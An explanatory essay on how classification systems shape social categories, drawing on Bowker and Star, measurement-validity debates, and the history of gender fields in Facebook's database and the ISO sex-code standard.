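# How Classification in Computer Systems Creates Social Categories and Ranks: Bowker and Star's Argument and the Case of Gender Fields

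## What Bowker and Star mean by classification and infrastructure

Classification is the sorting of people, things and events into categories, and every form, record and database depends on it. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argued that once an organisation builds categories into its paperwork and software, they help to make the world they describe. Bowker is a historian of information systems. Star (1954–2010), his wife, was a sociologist of science and technology. Their cases come mostly from medicine: the international list of causes of death, the grading of tuberculosis patients, and a catalogue of nurses' tasks. One chapter covers race classification in South Africa under apartheid. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the argument to computing, using the example of a website that requires users to pick "Male" or "Female" to create an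 account.

Bowker and Star also raise gender in the book's opening pages, where they invite readers to ignore their gender classification and use the nearest toilet, or to look for a library book shelved under the wrong number. Most people notice such categories only when one gets in their way, and much of the book's vocabulary is meant to help them notice sooner.

### Classification systems and standards

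Bowker and Star define a classification as a division of the world in space, time or both. A classification system is a set of boxes, real or figurative, that people sort things into to do some kind of work, such as running an office or producing knowledge. An email folder called "misc." counts, and so does a medicine cabinet with a top shelf for drugs that children must not touch.

Organisations also use categories that they don't share with outsiders. The sociologist Howard Becker learned from a relative at an airline that its desk clerks called a customer "an irate" if they were angry enough to pass on to a supervisor. Becker phoned the airline and calmly said he was an irate, and the rest of the conversation went unusually smoothly.

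A standard is a set of agreed rules for producing texts or material objects. It spans more than one community, lasts over time, and lets things work together at a distance. According to Bowker and Star, a single email in the late 1990s depended on more than two hundred formal internet standards. Professional bodies or states often enforce standards. The winning standard need not be the best one (the QWERTY keyboard and VHS videotape are the usual examples), and once many people depend on it, changing it is slow and expensive.

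Classifications and standards overlap but are not the same. One person's email folders are a classification that will never become a standard, while a list of diseases that every hospital must use is both. Any standard classifies in at least a minimal way, because it separates acceptable ways of doing something from unacceptable ones.

### The ideal system and the list of diseases

In the abstract, according to Bowker and Star, a classification system has three properties:

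1. It applies a consistent principle, such as descent in a family tree or date of arrival in a pile of letters.
2. Its categories are mutually exclusive, so each thing belongs in exactly one of them.
3. It is complete. A botanist who meets an unknown plant finds a place for it and does not simply leave it out.

Bowker and Star report that none of the handful of working systems they looked at meets these requirements. They also doubt that any system could. This is a conjecture, but their main case makes it easy to believe.

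That case is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the coded list that hospitals, insurers and governments use to record illnesses and causes of death. The *History of the development of the ICD* traces it to 1893, when the International Statistical Institute adopted a list of causes of death from a committee under Jacques Bertillon, head of statistics for the City of Paris. Revisions followed about every ten years, and the World Health Organization took over the work after the Second World War. Bowker and Star's book discusses the tenth revision. Hong and Zeng (2022), in *International Classification of Diseases (ICD)*, cover its successor, ICD-11.

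In *The History of Information Infrastructures*, Bowker (1996) attributes the push for an international list of causes of death largely to cholera. Pilgrims who left Mecca with the disease used to die during the slow journey home. Once railways and steamships brought them back to France alive and infectious, governments needed to know what people in other countries were dying of.

Bowker finds at least four principles of classification in the ICD. Entries go by the origin of a disease, by its site in the body, by the test that detects it, or by ethical or political considerations. The 1938 edition had one category for deaths by lightning and another for accidents from other electric currents, but the second excluded accidents in mines, in farming and in war, which had their own categories. An electrocution on a battlefield is medically much like one at home, but in Bowker's reading they were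 classified separately because different government departments wanted their own counts. Critics have therefore called the ICD a nomenclature, meaning an agreed set of names with no ordering principle behind it. The street names of Paris are another example, since they come from battles, trees and politicians.

Its categories are not exclusive either. A disease can have more than one code, and a death can have more than one cause. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, enough for about 34 million combinations on a certificate. Statisticians wanted one cause for each death, so they wrote rules for choosing it. Under a 1932 rule, a death due equally to cholera and leukaemia counted as cholera, because cholera was a matter of public health and leukaemia was not. Such rules, rather than anything about the patients, put each death in only one row of the table.

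The ICD is not a complete list of diseases. The word "Statistical" in the full title of the tenth revision means that it covers only diseases common enough to matter statistically. South African doctors noticed early on that the list, which originated in Paris, included little on tropical diseases. A diagnosis without its own category goes into a residual one, such as "not elsewhere classified". The ICD's designers spread these residual categories throughout the list and never put one at the top level, so that the uncertainty would stay local and not affect any single disease too much. When a community attributes a death to spirit possession, the World Health Organization allows a coder to enter it as a "non-existent disease". The list can thus cover every death on paper, though in this case the family would reject the label.

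### What fits on the sheet

Some limits on a classification have nothing to do with its subject. Bowker and Star write that the original ICD had some 200 diseases "not because of the nature of the ..." but because no more would fit on the large census sheets then in use. Bowker gives a slightly different account in an earlier article, where the list stayed at 200 headings for a long time because a standard folio sheet in a census office had that many lines.

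The published counts support this only loosely. The longest of Bertillon's three lists in 1893 had 161 titles. The *History of the development of the ICD* gives 179 groups for the 1900 revision and 200 titles for the 1938 one. So 200 looks more like a limit that the list gradually reached over 45 years than the size of the first edition. Bowker cites no document for the connection with the sheet, and his article contains a second reason why the list grew so little. The 1938 conference deliberately changed the contents and even the numbering as little as possible, so that new statistics would be comparable with old ones and clerks would not have to change their habits. The two explanations are compatible, and both concern record keeping rather than medicine.

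The machines used to code deaths provide better evidence for the general point. Officials in the United States tried repeatedly to code more than one cause per death, but failed until 1968, when a computer system took over selecting the underlying cause and multiple coding became routine. The contributing causes left out of earlier statistics cannot be recovered, and nobody in the 1920s could have known that these would later be the interesting part. Anyone who searches those statistics for early deaths from AIDS finds almost nothing, because the patients died of various infections and officials recorded only the infection.

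Computers increased the number of categories a system can handle, but there is still a limit. Bowker and Star say that a system with 20,000 boxes on every form is practically unusable for data entry, so somebody has to decide how fine the categories will be, and people's interests differ. In 1986, Star and a colleague, Gerson, found this kind of disagreement at a health insurance company. Doctors wanted very fine categories so that they could bill for each procedure separately, while data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted fewer, broader ones. Outsiders received a form and a codebook and knew nothing of the disagreement.

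### Infrastructure, inversion and naturalisation

Infrastructure, the shared technical and organisational base on which other work runs, typically hides quarrels like the one behind this form. The book takes its definition from *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), a study of collaborative software for geneticists at many sites. On their account, infrastructure sits inside other structures and reaches beyond any one site or event. People do not have to reinvent it each time they use it. Newcomers learn it as they join a community, and it shapes the community's habits and is shaped by them. It also inherits the strengths and weaknesses of whatever was there before, as optical fibres do when engineers lay them along old railway lines.

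The ICD fits the description well. It is built into many databases, doctors learn it during their training, and every country uses some version of it.

Bowker and Star write that "really good, usable systems disappear, almost by definition". People don't think about a good electricity grid when they switch on a lamp, but they notice it when the power fails. People also overlook infrastructure because it is so large and because, as Bowker and Star admit, reading about somebody else's infrastructure is dull. Yet a system that most people no longer notice can remain visible to others. Drivers obey traffic lights without thinking about them, while a blind pedestrian needs a signal that makes a sound.

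Infrastructural inversion, a term from Bowker's earlier work, is the deliberate study of this hidden layer. One example comes from Becker's sociology of art. Concerts last about three hours, and parking attendants, ticket takers, unions and the people who rent out theatres have arranged their work around that length. Composers occasionally write eight-hour pieces, but these are seldom performed because rearranging everything else is so expensive. A historian who studied only composers might attribute the usual length to taste.

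Inversion is partly a habit of paying attention to infrastructure and partly a claim about causes. Bowker and Star want to credit infrastructure with results that historians usually credit to great individuals, social movements or culture. The habit is hard to object to, but the causal claim needs proof in each case. For the ICD that proof is often missing, because officials destroyed many of the records of how they negotiated each revision. Bowker then has to infer the motives behind it from the finished list. For example, the 1938 edition separated suicide by crushing on the railways from other suicide by crushing, and Bowker makes the sensible but unproven guess that the railway authorities wanted the number.

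A category is naturalised when people forget that somebody made it, in particular circumstances, and could have made it differently. Bowker and Star give the example of "cut and paste" on a computer, which once struck them as a novelty but which they had come to use without noticing. Naturalisation takes time and can stop or reverse. It always happens within some community, so a stranger may find bizarre what a member takes for granted. A category gains a great deal of power when several communities have naturalised it, because each looks to the others and finds the category confirmed, and anyone who still objects begins to look mad or heretical. Elsewhere, Bowker and Star name gender and age as categories very tightly bound to a person, unlike, for example, a place in a queue, though they do not single out gender when discussing naturalisation.

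### The moral claim and the pragmatism behind it

Bowker and Star's ethical thesis is that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another." They add that this is unavoidable and not inherently bad, but it is still an ethical choice, so they call it "not bad, but dangerous". They do not object to classification as such. Hidden systems are necessary, they write in their last chapter, and not necessarily evil. Trouble begins when everybody takes the categories of powerful people for granted, or when a policy decision is built into a technical system where nobody can get at it.

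Some of Bowker and Star's examples have obvious moral weight. American immigration officials once classified some races and classes as desirable residents and others as undesirable, and the resulting quotas favoured affluent people from Northern and Western Europe. School tests give credit for certain skills and leave others invisible. Other examples, such as the victory of VHS over Betamax or the grading of seed for farmers, look neutral. Bowker and Star insist that these collective choices carry moral weight too, although a moral vocabulary built around individual decisions has few words for them.

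Bowker and Star claim that each standard and category silences some point of view, but the word "each" is hard to defend. A reader may accept the claim for immigration quotas and still wonder whose point of view a standard envelope size silences. The claim is informative where one can say who loses and how the loss affects them. Bowker and Star can do this for people under apartheid and for patients in tuberculosis sanatoria, whose lives the categories bent out of shape, an effect they call "torque".

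Bowker and Star work from pragmatism, the American school of philosophy that judges an idea by its consequences. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey and take from the sociologists W. I. and Dorothy Thomas the principle that things people perceive as real are real in their consequences. If a town believes in witches and has a procedure for identifying them, a woman it identifies may die at the stake whether or not witchcraft is real. The same principle settles, for the purposes of the book, whether the ICD is really a classification, since people consistently call it one and treat it as one. More generally, Bowker and Star study what categories do, without ruling on whether they correspond to a "real" or a "constructed" nature.

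Bowker and Star's pragmatism does not deny that a code on a death certificate can be wrong about the actual cause of death, but it gives little help in measuring the error. Doctors and statisticians want to know whether the code is correct, and Bowker and Star themselves cite research in which autopsies frequently disagreed with it.

The boldest statement in the book is that information systems, besides simulating categories that already exist, are "active creators of categories in the world". Since Bowker and Star will not say what is real and what is constructed, this has to mean that people act differently because the category is there, not that a form creates a new kind of person out of nothing. For example, a hospital pays a different bill, an official turns somebody away, or a person begins to respond to a label. Sometimes practice changes so much that the description becomes true,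 which Bowker and Star call convergence. Anyone who says that a form has created a category therefore needs some evidence of what people did before and after it, beyond the presence of a box on the form.

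## Measurement models, and whether consequences count towards validity

We need to know what a gender field measures, and how well, before we can ask how it affects people. Social scientists have a vocabulary for questions about measurement, and in *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) set out to introduce it to computer scientists, who mostly lacked it. They argue that many of the harms researchers find in computer systems come from a mismatch between what a system is supposed to measure and what it records.

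### From height to socioeconomic status

Jacobs and Wallach start with a person's height, which most people think of as easy to measure. Even so, somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may matter more than standing height. Suppose height means the distance from the soles of the feet to the top of the head of a person standing upright. Readings from a ruler will still vary a little, because the ruler tilts, its marks are coarse or the person reading it makes a mistake. Each reading fits a simple equation:

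recorded height = true height + error

Nobody can observe the true height directly, so statisticians call it a latent variable and infer it from the readings. This requires an error model, which is an assumption about how the errors behave. Statisticians usually assume that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so readings are too high about as often as too low. Over many readings the errors then cancel, and the average approaches the true height. If single readings have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres, because averaging divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of readings.

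Averaging doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do so more often and by more. If a man adds 3 centimetres to his height in every profile he writes, the average of 100 profiles is still 3 centimetres too high. Anyone relying on the site's figures would also overestimate the height difference between men and women.

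Unlike height, a construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. To operationalise a construct is to turn it into something that a person or program can record. The assumptions that link the two, stated or not, make up the measurement model. In the simplest model of socioeconomic status, status equals income. This model usually comes with an equally simple error model, in which recorded income equals actual income. Other analysts might assume that income rises with the square of status, or that it varies randomly around status. They could all start from the same payslips and arrive at different figures for the same person.

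Even the error model for income can harm people. Human Rights Watch found that Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, calculated claimants' monthly income from the wages they received during a one-month period starting when they applied. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and their benefit would fall. The system added the payments correctly but wrongly assumed that a month's deposits are the same as a monthly wage.

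### Reliability and validity

Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing such assumptions in two ways. One is to check reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result when the thing being measured hasn't changed. One of their examples is Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A "value-added" model, which rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, gave Clifford 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers seldom improve that fast, so the scores probably reflected something other than Clifford's teaching.

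Validity concerns whether the measurement is right. For Jacobs and Wallach it is a matter of degree, which people have to argue for with several kinds of evidence. They combine traditions from political science, education and psychology into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Income places a chief executive above a barista in socioeconomic status |
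| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income understates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A value-added model gave the teacher Sarah Wysocki a low score, although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents praised her |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct by mistake? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
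| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that are not already part of it? | Height should partly predict weight |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, but wealthy students with low incomes often don't |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A kitchen worktop at the right height for standing may be out of reach from a wheelchair |

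Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Bowker and Star use "convergence" differently, for the process in which the world changes until a description of it becomes true. Convergent validity can mislead when the measures share a flaw. American courts use a program called COMPAS to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and it counts new arrests as new crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other program that counts arrests, but that agreement would not be evidence that either program correctly handles crimes without an arrest or arrests of innocent people. Similarly, two databases that accept only "M" or "F" can agree with each other, but their agreement is not evidence that those categories fit the people recorded.

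### The two-option gender field as a measurement model

Jacobs and Wallach write no equation for gender. In the style of their other examples, the model behind a compulsory two-option field would be:

recorded value = gender, where the recorded value must be M or F

This is as crude as equating status with income, but easier to overlook because the database column is probably also called "gender". A programmer who uses the column to address one user as "Mr" and another as "Ms" adopts the assumption, even if nobody at the company has written it down.

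Jacobs and Wallach call gender an essentially contested construct because people hold different, sometimes conflicting theories of what it is, and these theories vary between cultures and over time. A user may take a form's gender question to be about identity, the body or the letter in a passport, and the form rarely specifies which. If a system needs this information, Jacobs and Wallach would ideally have people report it themselves, because guessing it from other data is likely to cause harm. A sign-up form does use self-reports, but the answers it accepts limit what people can report.

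An invented example shows how this differs from the errors of a ruler. A website has 1,000 users, of whom 490 are men, 495 are women and 15 are neither. All 15 want an account, so 6 of them choose M and 9 choose F. The database then contains 496 Ms and 504 Fs. Two very different populations could have produced exactly the same records:

| Users who fit neither option | Men | Women | M in the database | F in the database | Share recorded as M or F |
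|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 490 | 495 | 496 | 504 | 100% |
| 0 | 496 | 504 | 496 | 504 | 100% |
| 200 | 400 | 400 | 496 | 504 | 100% |

(In the last row, 96 of the 200 choose M and 104 choose F.)

The figure of 100% would be the same whoever the users were, because the form only allows them to be recorded as men or women. Its probability is 1 under every hypothesis about how many users are neither, so it cannot favour any of these hypotheses, including the one that every user is a man or a woman.

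Asking again does not correct these entries. Suppose the company asks all its users every month for a year, and the 15 give the same answer each time. The field then has perfect test–retest reliability and 15 wrong entries a month. If some of them alternate instead, the inconsistency is at least a clue, but a user who answers M six times and F six times averages halfway between the two, a value the database does not have and one that would be wrong for somebody who has no gender. The average of repeated ruler readings can reach the true length because both are on the same scale, but the true answer for these users is not on the scale the field uses.

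Overall accuracy also hides the problem. In the first row of the table, 98.5% of the entries are correct, which most companies would consider good for a sign-up form, but all the errors fall on the same 15 people, for whom accuracy is zero. If 5 of them had closed the page instead of choosing, the database would have 995 rows and still show 100%. To find those people, the company would have to look beyond the column, for example at abandoned sign-ups, complaints or a survey with an open question.

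### The footnote, and measurement as governance

Near the end of their paper, Jacobs and Wallach argue that measurement can create new social categories as well as wrong entries. People often treat measurements of a construct as if they were direct and free of error, they say. The measurements then come to stand in for the construct, and the assumptions behind them start to seem normal and spread through society. Jacobs and Wallach quote the historian Ken Alder, who wrote in *The Measure of All Things* (2002) that measures "create society", and add that Bowker and Star express the same view. A footnote illustrates the connection with a website where users can't create an account without selecting "Male" or "Female".

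The footnote is easy to misquote because it combines the words of different people. The sign-up form example and the statement that classification in computer systems "creates categories and stratifications in the world" are Jacobs and Wallach's own. The footnote ends with a quotation from Bowker and Star, who write that "seemingly purely technical issues" such as naming things and storing data make up much of human interaction and much of what people come to know as natural.

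Bowker and Star's sentence therefore does not address stratification, the ordering of groups so that some regularly receive less than others. The sign-up example shows sorting, and also exclusion, because anyone who refuses to choose gets no account. Ranking would require something more, such as a later decision about money or care that depends on the record. Jacobs and Wallach give a better example of ranking elsewhere in the paper, a health-care model that used patients' past costs to measure their medical needs. The footnote also gives no evidence of how users responded to such a form, so it illustrates the claim about creation without testing it.

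Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, treats the same kind of form as hidden governance. Jacobs lists decisions that developers build into a system: gender is a binary variable, users must select one of its two values to have an account, only users with a paid account can see certain data, and a button is labelled "Like". Jacobs argues that assumptions are decisions and that decisions reflect values. Whoever sets up the measurement decides who belongs in which category and what they may do, often without noticing. People also govern when they declare a finished system "fair" or "robust", because these are contested constructs too and somebody has to choose a test for them.

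Jacobs also describes an employer who measures the quality of staff by their average salary over the past three years. Even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate, hiring and promotion decisions based on this measure reflect existing pay gaps between men and women and between racial groups.

The argument works best for the account rule, because it determines who may enter, it applies to everyone, and the software enforces it without any official to whom a user could object. "Governance" fits the name of a button less well. If every design choice that affects people counts as governance, the word no longer distinguishes a rule from a habit. "Decision" may also be too strong for a default that a programmer copied from an older form, although Jacobs allows that nobody may have thought about the consequences. We would need to know the history of a particular company, such as Facebook,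 to tell whether anyone there chose two options for a reason.

### The dispute over consequential validity

Jacobs and Wallach ask how using a measurement shapes the world and whether people want to live in the world that results. They say people should not use a measurement in contexts where doing so would compromise values they wish to uphold. Few people would object to this advice, but specialists in educational and psychological testing have argued for decades about whether such consequences have anything to do with validity.

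Jacobs and Wallach trace the idea to Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), Messick distinguished the scientific question of whether a test is an adequate measure from the ethical question of whether people should use it for some purpose, which depends on the likely social consequences. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he placed both questions under the single concept of validity, which he defined as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this account, validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test itself. A "score" can be almost any coding of observed behaviour, including answers to a questionnaire.

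Messick gives two reasons for including consequences. First, names such as "intelligence" and "competence" carry value judgements, which are part of what a score means to the people who act on it. Second, unexpected effects can reveal that the testers have misunderstood the construct. But Messick rejected "consequential validity", the term Jacobs and Wallach use, as a separate type of validity, because he saw validity as a single concept and consequences as one aspect of it.

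Messick also held that consequences count against validity only when they come from a flaw in the measure, which may leave out part of the construct or let in something irrelevant. A history examination with difficult wording, for example, gives weak readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. If they lose a college place as a result, that harm counts against the examination's validity. If a group does badly because it really has learned less history, perhaps in worse schools, the harm is just as real, but Messick calls it a problem of social policy rather than validity.

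James Popham, an American testing specialist, stated the main objection in the title of a 1997 article, "Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept". Popham thought that people who develop and use tests should worry about the consequences, but under another name. The term remained in use, and Welner applies it to policies that judge teachers by their pupils' test scores, under which preparing for the test becomes the job. The testing profession's 1999 standards count consequences among five sources of validity evidence, because validation should show whether a test brings the benefits people expect from it. *Evidence based on Consequences of Testing*, a slide from NAGB, the board that oversees America's national school tests, calls this source the most controversial of the five.

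Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much narrower definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. On this view, researchers should validate a test by studying how the attribute produces the score. Neither the test's correlations with other things nor the effects of using it determine whether it is valid.

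Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, argue for keeping these matters apart. They treat whether a test measures what it should as a question of truth, whether anyone has good grounds to think so as a question of evidence, and whether people ought to use it as a question of ethics. They see no way to combine the answers into one verdict, because a strength in one cannot make up for a weakness in another. Precise measurement does not make a war crime any better, and an IQ test does not become a better measure because its use has helped society.

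Even the narrow definition of validity involves values. In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth* (2003), Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh defined a valid test as one for which the statement "scores on this test measure this attribute" is true. They then compared three theories of what "measure" means. On the first, numbers measure something only if they preserve relations that researchers have observed between people. IQ scores don't meet this condition, because two people with different patterns of right answers can get the same total. On the second, the attribute is simply a person's expected score on the test, so every test is valid, but only for its own score. On the third, a score must rise with one hidden attribute and, given that attribute, depend systematically on nothing else. They concluded that neither logic nor data forces the choice between these theories and that, "much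 to our surprise", norms and values enter at that point.

Shepard (2016), who defends the broader view, agrees with Borsboom and colleagues that testers need a theory of how people arrive at their answers, but denies that a concept is better merely because it is simpler. For Shepard, validity still includes the use of a test. Cizek takes a middle position, in which testers validate the meaning of a score and justify its use as two separate tasks. Part of the dispute is about the word *validity* itself. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* (2012) points out that the word has two accepted meanings, one about whether a test measures what it is supposed to and one about whether an interpretation is justifiable.

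### The gender field under both views

Borsboom and colleagues' definition shows what is wrong with the field in the invented example without considering consequences. Being a man or a woman causes most users to select M or F, so the field works for them. For the other 15, being neither has no distinctive effect on the record. Whether they appear as M or F depends on something else, perhaps an identity document or which option comes first. The field therefore fails as a measure of gender in general, though it could still be valid for a narrower purpose. If a clothes shop only needs to know which of two catalogues a customer wants, two options may cover every answer, although "Which catalogue would you like?" would be a better question.

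The company might reply that "gender" on its site means only the letter in the column. The field would then be valid by definition, like a test that measures only its own score, and nobody could learn anything from it about users' gender in any other sense. This is harmless as long as everyone remembers the definition.

Messick would find the same flaw and say that the measure leaves out part of its construct. If a user who is neither a man nor a woman cannot open an account because the form lacks an option for them, he would count that loss against validity. Borsboom and Wijsen would agree about what happened and why, and would call the measurement invalid, but they would treat the lost account as a separate, ethical problem.

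Accurate records can also do harm. Suppose a site records everyone's gender correctly, and an employer uses the data to hide advertisements for well-paid jobs from women. Borsboom and Wijsen would say that the measurement is valid and the use is wrong. Messick comes close to this view, writing that bad social consequences do not in themselves make the use of a test invalid. Jacobs and Wallach would call the same case a failure of consequential validity. Their version of the idea is considerably broader than Messick's, and Messick partly shared some of the objections to it.

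Whether validation includes consequences affects who has to look for problems. If it does, the team that builds the form must look into abandoned sign-ups before calling the form sound. If it doesn't, the team may consider its work finished, and nobody may address the ethical question. Borsboom and Wijsen's worry is also reasonable, because people who judge measurement and consequences together can excuse poor measurement when the intentions are good. A company might use its two-option field for a good purpose, such as checking that women receive equal pay, but 15 of its entries would still be wrong.

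Keeping the questions separate makes the gender field easier to analyse, as long as somebody asks all of them. It also shows that a field's validity is distinct from its power to create categories. An accurate gender column can affect who sees which job, while a badly designed one changes very little if no person or program ever reads it. Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires only that people's gender influence the record. If the record also influences how people live, as theories of looping effects suggest, people's gender and the record may come to agree for reasons that have little to do with good measurement.

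### Evaluating generative AI

Wallach and Jacobs have since applied the same ideas to AI systems that produce text. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, with Jacobs among the co-authors, argue that evaluating such systems is a measurement problem of the kind that social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. Developers want to know how well a system reasons or how often it demeans people, and these are abstract and contested concepts much like democracy or ideology. The paper adapts a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels:

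1. The background concept covers everything that people may mean by a term.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which specifies what to look for.
3. The measurement instruments are the practical tools, such as instructions for human annotators, classifiers and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the results.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The evaluators might choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They take a list of patterns from research in linguistics and psychology, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The systematised concept is the number of times these patterns occur in an output. The evaluators decide who will do the counting only after they have defined this concept. Sociolinguists know how to recognise the patterns, members of the groups may notice things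 that others miss, and online crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training.

The main reason to separate the definition from the tools is to let more people take part. Someone who cannot read a classifier's code can still object to a definition. In Wallach and colleagues' work in industry, a list of patterns turned out to omit calling disabled people "inspirational", which demeans them.

Wallach and colleagues say that many existing evaluations do not define the concept they are meant to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, go straight from a broad description of a stereotype to examples from crowdworkers. The workers have to use their own ideas of what counts, and may disagree about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. A related problem is that results on tests of mathematical reasoning sometimes correlate with how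 often particular numbers occur in a system's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. This is a failure of discriminant validity, which cannot be detected from a high score alone.

The paper keeps all seven aspects of validity and widens consequential validity further to include the effects of carrying out the evaluation, such as burnout among annotators after burdensome training and too many pilot studies. Burnout is a good reason to change the working conditions, but it is hard to see how it makes the measurement less valid unless the annotations get worse. Other consequences come from how developers use the results. If they suppress every output the instrument flags as demeaning, they may also block useful answers to disabled users who want help writing about their own lives.

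Wallach and colleagues argue for their framework without testing it against the usual practice, so it is still unclear how much it improves evaluations. They also warn that better measurements will not necessarily change how companies build or use AI. Even a careful definition has limits, because the list of groups it covers works much like a list of permitted values. If evaluators count only text that demeans women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, a system that constantly insults a religious minority can still score zero, the best possible result.

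## A sign-up form with two gender options, and the database behind it

Jacobs and Wallach's example ends at the sign-up page, where a user picks "Male" or "Female" or goes without an account. After that, one program checks the answer, a database stores it, and other programs may read it for years. At each step the company has a list of permitted values, meaning the answers its software will accept there, and these lists may differ. In the best-documented case, Facebook gave users 56 new gender options in 2014, but outside developers who requested a user's gender still received "male", "female" or nothing.

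### From the form to the advertiser's menu

Suppose Dana opens an account on a social network. The sign-up page has two buttons, labeled "Female" and "Male." Dana presses one, and the browser sends the company a short code, such as F or 1.

If Dana presses neither, a small program blocks submission and displays a message such as "Please select your gender". This check is separate from the list of options, so the same two buttons can belong to a compulsory question or an optional one. Often the only way to find out which is to try to skip the question.

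The company's software then adds a row to a database that has a column for gender. The column may accept more values than the form offers. If the question used to be optional, for example, the column needed a way to record a missing answer, and that value can remain long after the company makes the question compulsory. A commentator in the New Statesman pointed out that a column can hold three possible values as easily as two. Storing data in binary does not limit a gender field to two values.

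Other companies' programs request data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands one program uses to get data from another, rather than reading the column directly. The reply may leave out or change some of the data. On Facebook, an app with only the basic permission can read a user's name and picture but not their gender, according to *User*, a reference page for developers published by Facebook's parent company, Meta.

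Meta's *Basic Targeting*, a guide to placing advertisements through software, describes a separate "genders" setting for advertisers, where 1 targets men and 2 targets women. An advertiser who leaves it empty targets people regardless of gender.

| Layer | Who decides the permitted values | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The company's designers | Anyone who opens the page |
| Check for empty answers | Its programmers | Users who try to skip the question |
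| Database column | Its database engineers | Its own staff |
| API | The company, when it decides what to release | Outside developers with permission |
| Advertiser's menu | The company, with its customers in mind | Advertisers |

Dana takes part only in the first two layers, and has no say in the values at any of them.

### The standard codes for sex

Engineers who need codes for such a column can take them from an international standard that dates from 1977. The current edition is ISO's *Information technology — Codes for the representation of human sexes* (2022), usually known by its number, ISO/IEC 5218. It has four codes:

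- 0: not known
- 1: male
- 2: female
- 9: not applicable

The standard exists so that computers in different countries can exchange records cheaply and with little human help. A Finnish office may write "nainen" and a French one "féminin", but both can send a 2. Countries can still use their own letters, such as M and F, domestically. In Bowker and Star's terms, the list is a classification because it sorts people, and also a standard because many organisations share it.

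ISO's numbering codes men as 1 and women as 2. ISO says the order follows the predominant practice of the countries that took part and implies no importance or ranking. That is a fair defense of the numbering, because the digits serve only as names. The order of the codes is therefore not good evidence that a database ranks men above women.

The standard's omissions have more practical effect. ISO lists no definitions, so a reader cannot tell whether "male" refers to anatomy, chromosomes or an entry on a birth certificate. The 2022 edition also makes clear that the codes do not cover gender identities, which some applications may need. A website that asks for users' gender and stores the answers under these codes therefore uses them outside their stated scope.

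The standard also has no code for a known answer other than male or female. A clerk who receives one has to enter 0, which records the answer as unknown, or 9, which records the question as not applicable. The distinction between 0 and 9 is also a little unclear. Most of the national translations in the standard render 9 as "not applicable", but the Brazilian one is "nenhuma resposta", or "no answer", which sounds more like a reason to enter 0.

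### Facebook's gender field from 2004 to 2014

In *The gender binary will not be deprogrammed* (2017), Rena Bivens, a communication scholar at Carleton University in Ottawa, traced Facebook's own gender codes through the company's first ten years. The study combines a history of Facebook's programming decisions about gender with queries Bivens sent to the Graph API, the interface through which outside programs get data about Facebook users. The Graph API Explorer lets a developer type in a request and read the reply.

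When Facebook opened in 2004, its sign-up page had no gender question. The profile page had one, with "male" and "female" as the only answers, but users could leave it blank. The database therefore had to allow three values:

- 0: undefined
- 1: female
- 2: male

These codes for men and women are the reverse of ISO's and of those that advertisers on Facebook use today. A program that copied the numbers between systems without converting them would record every man as a woman and every woman as a man.

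Bivens describes the 0 as a placeholder, deep in the software, for users outside the binary. But it also covered people who were in a hurry or did not want to tell Facebook their gender, so nobody could have counted non-binary users by counting zeros.

Facebook later began to press its members to choose a gender. Carleton University (2016), summarising the study, calls the optional field a major obstacle once Facebook realised that gender was valuable data. Publicly, Facebook cited translation problems instead. According to InternetNews' *Facebook Wants to Know Your Gender* (2008), the site had recently expanded from English to 15 more languages. Its automatic messages called a user of unknown gender "they", which doesn't work in languages where the plural is always masculine or feminine. Translators complained, and users who had not stated their sex often appeared as the wrong one.

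Users could still opt out of choosing a gender in 2008. Naomi Gleit, a product manager, said that year that groups who found the male/female distinction too limiting had already objected, so the company knew of the complaint more than five years before it added other genders. The New Statesman commentator says the choice became compulsory in 2011, and Bivens also found a compulsory two-option field on the sign-up page.

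Facebook's terms of service forbade users from giving false personal information, but a person who was neither a man nor a woman had to give a false gender to join.

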